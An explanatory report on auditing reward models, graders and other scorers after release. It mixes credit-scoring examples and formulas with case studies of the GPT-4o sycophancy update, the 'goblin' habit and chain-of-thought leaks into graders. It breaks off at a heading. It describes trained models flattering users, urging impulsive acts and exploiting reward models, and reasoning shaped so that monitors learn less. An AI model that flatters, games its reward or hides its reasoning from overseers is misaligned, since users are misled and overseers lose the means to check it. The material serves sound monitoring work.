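# Auditing and monitoring reward models and other automated scoring systems after release

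## What is a reward model, and when does it count as released?

*Scorer* here means any automated system that gives an answer, a person or a case a score or ranking that somebody or something then acts on. Banks use scores to make lending decisions, exam boards to award grades, hospitals and welfare offices to sort people, and AI companies to train language models. Scorers need monitoring after they go into use because the people and answers they rate change over time and because testing before launch misses some faults.

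Credit scoring is an automated scoring system that most adults in the United States have encountered. *What is a credit score?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes the score as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to repay a loan on time. A formula computes it from the person's credit report, and most scores fall between 300 and 850. In a FICO score, the most widely used brand, payment history counts for 35 per cent, total debt for 30, the length of the credit history for 15, and new credit and the mix of loan types for 10 each, according to the CFPB's *Understanding credit scores*. Lenders use the score to decide whether to lend, how much and at what interest rate. Landlords and insurers use it too.

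The lender wants to know whether this borrower will repay this loan. Nobody can measure that in advance, so the formula uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the scorer's owner cares about. The two can differ. For example, a careful person who has never borrowed may be likely to repay but has almost no record to score.

### From preferences to a number

A *reward model* is a scorer trained on human or AI preferences and used to rate a language model's answers, usually during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the company gives a language model a prompt, rates its answers, and updates the model so that higher-rated answers become more likely. Any number used as a rating in this loop is a *reward signal*, and the language model being updated is the *trained model*. Developers use a reward model because training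 involves far too many answers for people to rate by hand.

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of such pairs from the chip company Nvidia. The researchers took prompts that people had typed to chatbots and had two different language models answer each one. Three to five annotators then compared the two answers on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not consult a language model. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions produced 40,476 comparisons.

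Cleaning the data matters as much as collecting it. The team discarded any comparison in which an annotator had called both answers invalid. For the rest, they kept the three verdicts that agreed most closely, and dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points. Agreement in the finished data is very high (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the filtering. The data still reflects the annotators' working habits. Annotators managed by one contractor mostly gave firm verdicts, while those managed by another mostly gave verdicts close to a tie, though easier prompts may explain some of the difference. The guidelines also told annotators of computer code to check that it contained enough explanatory comments. A reward model trained on these pairs will pick up both these habits and the preference for commented code.

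Human labelling on this scale is expensive, so AI now produces many of the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 26 million pairs. People verified a small core of these, and language models labelled or filtered the rest.

The usual way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

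P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made. In practice, the reward model is a language model with the part that predicts the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number.

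The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves all the predictions the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device". A score of 3.1 does not show that an answer is good, and it may not mean the same thing in the next version of the reward model.

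The pairs are also judgements, made under instructions and time pressure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A lender can check credit scores against outcomes, because it learns within a few years who repaid and who defaulted. For most questions put to a chatbot, no later event shows which of two answers was better, so the owner can only check a reward model against more judgements.

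### Graders and programmatic checks

Two other kinds of scoring system do the same job as reward models in training. One is the *grader*, a language model prompted to read an answer and score it, often against a written rubric. In an example from OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a tool the company is retiring, the grader is instructed to give 1 for an exact match with a reference answer, 0.5 for a rough match in meaning and 0 otherwise.

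Rubrics for open-ended tasks are longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each prompt has its own criteria, with positive weights for things the answer should do and negative weights for things it should avoid. The grader marks each criterion yes or no. Ignoring minus signs, the reward is the weight of the good criteria met plus the weight of the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight. Suppose a medical question carries 5 points for the right dose, 3 for mentioning a side effect and minus 2 for inventing a source. An answer that gets the dose right, leaves out the side effect and invents nothing scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

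A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model because its criteria are in plain words. It is also easier to change, for better or worse, because editing one sentence creates a different scorer without a training run. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that when a rubric misses an important requirement, the reward can mislead even though the grader's written feedback reads well.

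Programmatic checks involve no learned judgement. A few lines of code compare a maths answer with the known solution, or run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether software gives the right output. (OpenAI's documentation calls these "graders" too.) They are precise and need little compute, but they work only where somebody can write down the rule. Even there they measure a proxy, since software can pass every test and still fail on a case that the tests leave out. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds that being able to check an answer does not settle what to reward, because a developer may also care about style, consistency or length.

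Developers combine all of these. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model from China, describes general training that uses rule-based rewards, reward models and generative graders together. It reports that reward models give steady signals and make training efficient, but that the model being trained more easily learns to exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative graders, it says, are harder to exploit this way but give noisier scores. Examining only the reward model would therefore cover only part of what shaped GLM-5.

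### Three routes to release

A scorer counts as released once something outside the team that built it depends on its scores. A reward model can be released in three ways.

A reward model can run live, as credit-scoring systems do. A chatbot operator can have the language model draft several answers, use the reward model to score them, and show the user only the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-N. Live scorers can also filter out bad answers, rank search results or grade exam scripts. Each score applies to a particular case, so an investigator with access to the logs can look it up.

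A developer can also publish the reward model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its scores, for anyone to download and reuse. The Skywork team released eight reward models this way. The publisher cannot recall the copies or see how people use them, and faults can carry over into models built from them. The Skywork paper found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. Checking one of these models against another may therefore miss faults they share.

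The third way is internal use, in which a company trains a language model with the scorer and releases only the language model. Reward models reach most people this way, although it is an odd sort of release because the public never uses the scorer directly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A borrower whom a bank turns down can at least ask about a score, even though many of the scores that lenders buy are not sold to consumers, as the CFPB's *The impact of differences between consumer and creditor purchased credit scores* notes. A ChatGPT user has no score to ask about, because the reward model rated other answers before the update was released and affects the user only through the habits the language model learned from those ratings.

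A bank that corrects its scoring formula scores the next applicant correctly, but an AI company that corrects its reward model changes nothing for users until it retrains and re-releases the language model or goes back to an older version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update that flattered users. It therefore makes sense to treat an internal reward model as released for as long as any model trained on it is in service, even if the company no longer runs the reward model itself.

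### How training enlarges a small fault

In internal use, the trained model can also show a fault far more strongly than the scorer does. Suppose the annotators slightly favor answers that flatter the user, and the reward model has learned a bonus of 0.2 for flattery. If two answers are otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the flattering one a probability of sigmoid(0.2), or about 0.55, of being preferred. A pairwise accuracy test would barely detect this, because the bonus reverses the ranking only when the better answer would otherwise lead by less than 0.2.

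When developers train a language model on that reward, they commonly have it maximise the reward minus a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that the penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, whose scores are least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. The penalty's weight, β, sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given departure from the starting model.

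This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β).

With β = 0.05, the bonus multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.2/0.05) = e^4, or about 55. If the starting model flattered in 2 per cent of its answers, its odds of 2 to 98 become about 109 to 98, so the trained model flatters in 53 per cent. The annotators' own odds were only 1.22 to 1, and the factor of 55 is 1.22 raised to the twentieth power, since 1/β = 20.

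The result depends heavily on β:

| KL weight β | Odds multiplied by | A 2% habit becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 53% |
| 0.02 | about 22,000 | 99.8% |

A weight of 0.05 is not extreme. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported the best results with weights of about 0.01 to 0.02, and *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used 0.02 and 0.03 in its experiments. The comparison is loose because the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between reward models.

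The 53 per cent figure comes from an idealised calculation and is not a forecast for any actual product. The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, that the language model can take on any distribution of answers, and that flattering and plain answers earn the same rewards apart from the bonus. Real training stops short of the optimum, and some of it has no KL penalty. GLM-5's developers, for example, removed the penalty from their reasoning stage to speed up improvement. Without the penalty, the formula sets no limit, and the outcome depends on how long training runs and how large its steps are.

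The direction of the effect has better support. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that optimisation increases a behaviour when it is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. They tested this on questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Best-of-N selection produced more agreement as N grew on the roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions where agreement scored higher on average, and less on the others.

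Best-of-N also shows why the route of release matters. If 2 per cent of drafts flatter, only about 28 per cent of batches of 16 independent drafts contain a flattering one, so live selection from 16 can't push the rate of flattery above that. Training doesn't have this limit, but with either method, a starting model that never flattered would stay at zero.

Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest change that prevents the increase is to subtract a penalty from the reward of each flattering answer. In the example, the penalty is exactly 0.2. This requires a reliable detector of flattery, which they concede is hard to build because agreement is often implicit. It also requires someone who has noticed the bonus and has the authority to remove it.

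Four kinds of work are relevant here, and people often confuse them. *Validation* checks, before or during use, that a scorer is fit for its stated purpose. *Monitoring* measures the scorer repeatedly while it is in use. An *audit* is a bounded examination against stated criteria, with a recorded result. *Change control* sets the rules for who may alter the scorer, which tests must come first, and how to undo the change.

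## What has gone wrong with reward signals already in use?

Most of what the public knows about faults in live reward signals comes from the companies that had them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have described three cases in enough detail to reconstruct what changed, who noticed and how long the fault lasted. Two of the faults caused odd behaviour in ChatGPT that users saw. The third concerned what graders could read during training, which nobody outside the companies could have seen.

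### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By spring 2025, OpenAI had issued five major updates in about a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model for review. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

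The signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement).

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without any fault in the main signal. Suppose the main signal takes 0.3 off the reward of a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal adds 0.5. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If the thumbs signal has half the weight, flattery raises the combined reward by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.10. The net effect becomes a bonus once the thumbs signal's weight exceeds three-eighths, and training magnifies the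 net effect. In the idealised calculation from the previous section, with β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.10 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 7. Testing each signal on its own would not reveal the problem, because only the weights have changed.

The update passed its checks. Results were generally good on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed datasets to measure maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

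OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Their approval was weaker evidence than it looked because the company's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to flatter users would also do well on such a test.

OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, were the first to notice a problem. Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable metrics than to the testers' unease, which it later described as the wrong call.

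The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made it clear to OpenAI that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

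In two posts over the following days, OpenAI promised to change its process. It said it would:

- treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improve its offline and A/B tests generally;
- give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch;
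- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave;
- revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

Later OpenAI documents give only partial evidence that these changes are in force. The March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reports on the model's testing, describes a pilot in which OpenAI used deidentified conversations, broadly representative of recent traffic, to estimate before release how often the new model would show safety-relevant behaviours. OpenAI had promised broader offline tests of this kind, but ten months later this one was still a pilot. It does not show whether a tester's concerns can now delay a launch, which was the promise that mattered most in April 2025. The history of the goblins offers a little more evidence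 about that.

### The goblin habit, November 2025 to April 2026

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also said that a single default personality could not suit every user and that it was building several to choose from. It later offered one called "Nerdy". In the system prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and training included a reward signal to encourage that style.

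In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include them in the search. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company did not find these increases alarming. A single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and no evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had spiked.

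Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, in early 2026, and both users and employees noticed. This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality setting. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, which made goblin mentions about 78 times as frequent per response as in other responses. An internet trend would have spread more evenly across the settings, so the company suspected its own personality training.

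To test the suspicion, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task produced during training. Codex checked how each reward signal had scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins and answers that did not. The Nerdy signal stood out, giving higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. Easier tasks cannot explain the difference, because each comparison was between answers to the same task. The audit does not show whether the signal favoured the words themselves or a playful style in which they tend to occur, but the model picked up the words either way.

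That explained the goblins under the Nerdy setting. But the remaining third of the mentions came from users who had never chosen it, and the Nerdy reward had applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Goblins stayed much rarer in ordinary answers, but ChatGPT gives 39 ordinary answers for every Nerdy one, so even a low rate produces many mentions.

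Reusing the model's own output as training data probably contributed to the habit. Developers often use answers that a model produced during training as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. A word that earned a higher reward in one setting can then enter the examples, and the next model copies it with no reward involved. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate uses of the word.

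OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex's prompt. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet after launch the model used the words more than GPT-5.4 had.

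Informal reports from staff and users clearly had more influence here than the testers' unease had in 2025, since they prompted both investigations. OpenAI still launched GPT-5.5 with the habit. That decision is defensible because the quirk was harmless, but this also makes it a poor test of the promise to block launches. The comparison is also limited because anyone can search for the word "goblin". If a reward signal slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, there would be no single word to count, and the problem might take longer than four months to identify.

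### Graders that could read private reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a private working text, before they answer. Developers read it for evidence of how a model reached its answer and what it was trying to do. If a grader can also read it, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score, which makes the text less reliable as evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep it out of grading for this reason, but both failed to do so during part of the training of several models. The graders may have applied their criteria correctly, but software passed them text they should not have received.

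*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, traces Anthropic's trouble with avoiding training on the chain of thought (CoT) back several models. With Claude Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid the practice. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). With the next model, Opus 4.6, it reported a technical error that had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01 per cent of training, mostly near the end.

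In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger leak in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Reward code had been able to see the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals. The leak occurred only in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and maths tasks. In some cases the reasoning also reached reward models. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the leak had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

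Before a training run, Anthropic checked the tasks for rewards that a model could exploit and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. During the run, it monitored episodes for misbehaviour, and in a test a key part of this monitoring detected about 90 per cent of a set of realistic exploits. Both checks can miss a grader that reads something it should not if the task is well designed and the model behaves properly.

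In August 2026 Anthropic revised its April figures in a broader risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The new estimates of the share of training episodes with leaked reasoning were 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview, 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.7, 0.27 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 0.2 per cent for Opus 4.6. The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the August figures count only episodes that the company trained on. More worryingly, Anthropic found the later leaks through further analysis after it had believed that almost all of them were removed. Mowshowitz adds that the company now thinks the leak substantially reduced how much a reader can learn from Mythos Preview's reasoning.

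According to a news report on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic regards the 2.7 per cent as a lower bound and aims to get below 0.1 per cent with new controls. A blog post on the same document, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), lists remedies that include hiding the reasoning by default and building tripwires into graders.

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in the 4.6 models should have taken a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch most such faults before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen grader inputs, knowing what to look for, would almost certainly have found a leak that affected 8 per cent of inputs. This method is much weaker against small leaks. If a leak affects 0.2 per cent of inputs, a sample of 100 has only an 18 per cent chance of including an exposed one, and at 0.01 per cent the chance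 falls to 1 per cent. In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood Research suggests that the error arose because many groups built training tasks in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was responsible for preventing it.

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training has graded a model's reasoning, and ran it over past training runs. It found that graders for several recent models had had access to the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of episodes. OpenAI investigated whether this had made the models' reasoning less informative and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It gave a draft of its findings to Redwood Research before publication, and Redwood wrote *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* in response (CoT is chain of thought and RL is reinforcement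 learning).

OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. It compared the rewards given by graders with and without access to the reasoning, and found no clear difference. It also tracked a "monitorability score", which measures how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing, and the score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score.

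The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that news of the leak would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect but not a small one, because graders disagree with each other anyway. In OpenAI's test, graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If two such graders without access disagree 3 per cent of the time, as the reviewer thought plausible, the test could miss a 1 per cent change caused by the reasoning.

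Small effects matter because training runs are so large. The reviewer supposed that 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, or about 15 in every million of the model's episodes, contained an openly worrying statement in the reasoning, and that the grader marked down those episodes and no others. Such statements could gradually disappear while the monitorability score stayed the same. The review mistakenly gives a figure ten times higher than 15 in a million, which makes the scenario look stronger than it is. Whether so small a share could change a model depends on the total number of episodes, and OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed worrying statements in the models' reasoning at roughly 3 per cent.

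OpenAI's best answer to this was a set of experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning and looked for changes. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The reviewer found this compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but noted that rarer features could change at a different speed. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered the rare-statement scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The review concludes that the published case is "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that a company selects its evidence to reassure.

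### What the cases have in common

| | GPT-4o update | Goblin habit | Exposed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | New thumbs signal weakened the main reward signal | Reward for one personality favoured creature words | Graders received private reasoning |
| Who noticed first | Expert testers, then users | Users and a safety researcher | Company staff, at OpenAI through an automated scan |
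| How long it lasted | Rollback began 3 days after full rollout | About 4 months from first count to withdrawal of the personality; persisted in GPT-5.5 | Several successive models at Anthropic |
| Checks that missed it | Offline, safety and A/B tests | Routine evaluations and training metrics | At Anthropic, task review and training monitoring |
| What the company did | Changed the system prompt, restored the old version | Removed the signal, filtered data, added an instruction | Fixed leaks and added detection; OpenAI sought outside review |

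The usual test of a reward model, which measures how often it picks the answer people preferred, probably would not have revealed the fault in any of these cases. The thumbs signal may have predicted thumbs-ups very well, and the Nerdy signal may have measured nerdiness well. The faults lay in how one signal was weighted against another, how a reward's effects spread beyond its intended setting, and what text reached the grader. These are properties of the whole training system, and a team responsible for one scorer could easily miss them.

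The routine checks also raised no alarm, and people found the faults when they looked for something specific. A lack of alerts can also mean that a check isn't running, as in a related failure Mowshowitz describes from Anthropic's August report, which involved a different type of scorer. For almost a year, conversations from a human-feedback vendor, some 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people, bypassed the classifiers that screen for biological risks because they carried an "internal use" flag.

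Repair was quick only where the company could go back to a model from before the fault. Anthropic could do this in 2026, when another training error, a faulty dataset, taught the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to misbehave as well as to report misbehaviour. It caught the error before release and restarted training from an earlier point. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with its habit of mentioning goblins and an instruction not to do so. The effects of leaked reasoning may be even harder to undo, because companies train new models partly on the output of old ones. In its review, Redwood Research worries more about new models inheriting these effects than about the small amount of accidental grading itself.

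All three accounts rest mainly on what the companies chose to disclose. Users could see the flattery and the goblins, but only OpenAI could trace them to a reward signal, and it published the percentages without the underlying data. Three cases also cannot show how common such faults are, since a company can only report a fault that it has found. Even specialists outside the companies cannot supply the missing information. In its post criticising Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake as Anthropic.

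## What should be measured while a scorer is in use?

A monitor can only catch faults in what it measures, and the routine checks in the previous section measured the wrong things. The most direct check compares a scorer's output with *reference labels*, which are judgements or outcomes obtained independently of the scorer. These labels are slow or expensive to get. A bank that counts defaults over 12 months must wait a year to learn whether this month's scores were right.

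So in the meantime, owners watch signals that are easier to collect. The easiest is the distribution of scores, followed by disagreement among scorers, calibration, agreement with fresh labels, and effects on users. Owners use all of them to look for *drift*, a change over time in what a scorer is given to score or in how its scores relate to what they should measure.

### Score distributions

A distribution check needs no labels. The owner records what share of cases fell into each band of scores when the scorer was new, and compares those shares with the current ones. Banks usually sum up the difference with the *population stability index* (PSI):

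PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e),

where e is the expected share of cases in a band, a is the actual share now, and the sum runs over all the bands. Suppose a lender's applicants once fell into five equal bands, and a year later the bands hold 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
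| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.135 |

By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The lender's 0.135 would count as small. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes these cut-offs as rules of thumb that are hard to justify statistically. They don't depend on the number of cases or bands. When nothing has changed, the index averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of cases. With five bands and only 40 cases, chance alone gives about 0.1. If a band that used to contain cases is now empty, the index is infinite.

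Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem of flagging trivial changes when the sample is large. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15 per cent. They suggest also reporting the overlap, which is calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each band and adding these up. The overlap for the lender above is 85 per cent, which a manager can understand without knowing any statistics.

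None of these measures explains why a distribution moved. Suppose a credit score treats recent enquiries as a sign of risk, and a new lender looks up everyone's record for a marketing campaign. Scores get worse although nobody has become less likely to repay. Two real changes among applicants can also cancel out and leave the average score unchanged, so it is worth checking the inputs as well as the scores.

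A scorer can have a serious fault even when its inputs look similar overall and its average score barely changes. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to rate the toxicity of online comments, using older comments from a public dataset, and tested it on comments from 2017. Their measure of overall change in the text reached 0.08, far below its alarm threshold of 0.30, and the average toxicity score moved by less than 0.001. Yet the share of comments attacking someone's identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed had risen by 1.2 points.

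The lax threshold makes the text measure look worse than it is. The measure raised no alert even when Xin and colleagues switched to a different dataset of hate speech, collected to be hard for classifiers, on which the scorer missed 29 per cent of toxic comments. But no threshold would have made the average score a useful warning in the first test, because it had barely changed. The measures that did respond tracked either one kind of harm or missed comments, and both relied on labels already in the dataset.

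### Why rising rewards are ambiguous

Someone should investigate when a lender's scores rise, but a reward model's scores are supposed to rise during training, as the trained model's answers move into higher bands. An alarm set on the PSI would therefore go off in every successful training run. The PSI will also be the same whether the answers moved up by improving or by exploiting a weakness in the reward model. It doesn't even show whether scores rose or fell: in the example above, it would still be 0.135 if the shares had moved the other way, to 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent.

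The index is still useful when the answers should not have changed. For example, a developer can rescore a fixed set of answers after a software update, and any change in the scores then comes from the scorer.

During training, the owner needs to measure the *reward-truth gap*, the difference between the reward given to the trained model's current answers and their independently judged quality. If the reward rises but judged quality does not, the model is probably exploiting the scorer.

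To measure the gap between a reward model's scores and people's preferences, a developer has to put both on the same scale, because the raw scores have no natural zero. Both can be expressed as win rates. The developer has the current model and a fixed older version answer the same prompts, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the reward model's scores into a prediction of how often the new answer wins, and asks people which answer they prefer. If the reward model predicts that new answers win 73 per cent of the time and people choose them 58 per cent of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points.

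Reinforcement learning tends to widen the gap between the answers a reward model was trained on and the answers it scores, starting with the first update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that people usually compare answers written before reinforcement learning, which then makes the language model's answers less and less like the ones they compared.

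Collecting more comparisons of old answers does not make a reward model as accurate as possible on the new answers it scores during training. No reward model can reproduce human preferences perfectly, so it has to be more accurate on some answers than on others, and even unlimited data of this kind would give the best fit to the old answers. The mismatch is even larger for a reward model trained on a public dataset such as HelpSteer3, because other language models wrote the answers in it.

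A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar answers. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which accuracy dropped from 72.3 to 65.7 per cent after researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. Training changes answers less crudely, but it pushes them towards whatever the reward model overrates.

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the drift without new labels. They periodically retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current model is more likely to write. For a pair of answers, the weight is

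(new probability of A / old probability of A) × (new probability of B / old probability of B).

In a summarisation test with a small language model, the method raised the share of summaries judged better than a reference summary from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent. The test used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

It is less clear that the reweighting produced this gain. The researchers also changed the KL penalty so that it kept the model close to its latest version instead of its original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, while the full method reached 71.7. They also stabilised the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which shrinks a millionfold difference in probability to a difference of about 1.4 per cent in weight. If the trained model learns a trick that appears in none of the old answers, reweighting the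 old labels will not reveal it, so somebody has to judge the new answers.

### Disagreement among scorers

The easiest way to check a scorer in use is to compare it with a second scorer. Liu and colleagues recommend tracking how often different scorers disagree, how often they reject answers, and which answers get an unusually high reward but little support from an independent check. These high-reward answers deserve the most attention, because an exploited reward model gives high scores to answers that another scorer may rate as ordinary. Reading the 20 most extreme cases each week would take one person an hour or two.

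Checking scores mostly takes computing time. In the comparisons Liu and colleagues collected, models that write out a judgement took about 5 times as long as reward models that output only a number, and in one case more than 100 times as long. A developer can therefore run a fast reward model on every answer and send only the uncertain or very highly rated ones to a slower grader, and then to people.

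When two scorers disagree, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose each picks the wrong answer in 20 per cent of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 32 per cent of pairs and are both wrong on only 4 per cent. If they make the same mistakes, they never disagree and are both wrong on 20 per cent. Shared mistakes are a real risk because many leading reward models share a base model or training data. For example, two scorers trained on the preferences of people who enjoy flattery will both score flattering answers highly. A second scorer is most informative when it works differently from the first, as a programmatic check does.

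### Calibration and the gap during training

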